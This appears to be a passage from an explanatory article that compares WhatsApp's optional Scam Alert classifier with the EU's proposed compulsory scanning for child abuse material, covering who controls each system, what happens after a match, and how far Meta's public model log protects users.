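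In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have required encrypted services to search for child sexual abuse material and grooming. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position but supported a permanent legal basis for companies to scan voluntarily. These were negotiating positions, and talks on the final law continued into 2026. Both positions concern child abuse, so neither would have required WhatsApp to look for scams.

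### How Scam Alert differs from compulsory scanning

Scam Alert could run exactly the same kind of classifier as a compulsory system. The main differences are in who controls it and what happens after it flags a message:

| | Scam Alert | Compulsory scanning with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it runs | The user | The law or the company |
| Who learns of a match | The recipient | The company or the authorities |
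| Likely result of a false alarm | An unnecessary warning | An investigation or a blocked account |

This arrangement suits fraud detection because the recipient usually wants to avoid being cheated, so a warning can help even if nobody else learns about the message. A warning would do little to stop two people who willingly exchange abuse images, since both would ignore it or turn it off. Scam Alert's success would therefore be weak evidence that optional tools can replace compulsory ones for child protection, and equally weak evidence that compulsory scanning would be safe.

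Critics may still worry that Scam Alert makes compulsory scanning easier to introduce, because it puts a working classifier inside the app. Meta's public log offers some protection because the company couldn't secretly send one dissident a different model. But a government could openly order Meta to change the model for everyone and report what the model detects. The log would record the new version but wouldn't prevent its release.
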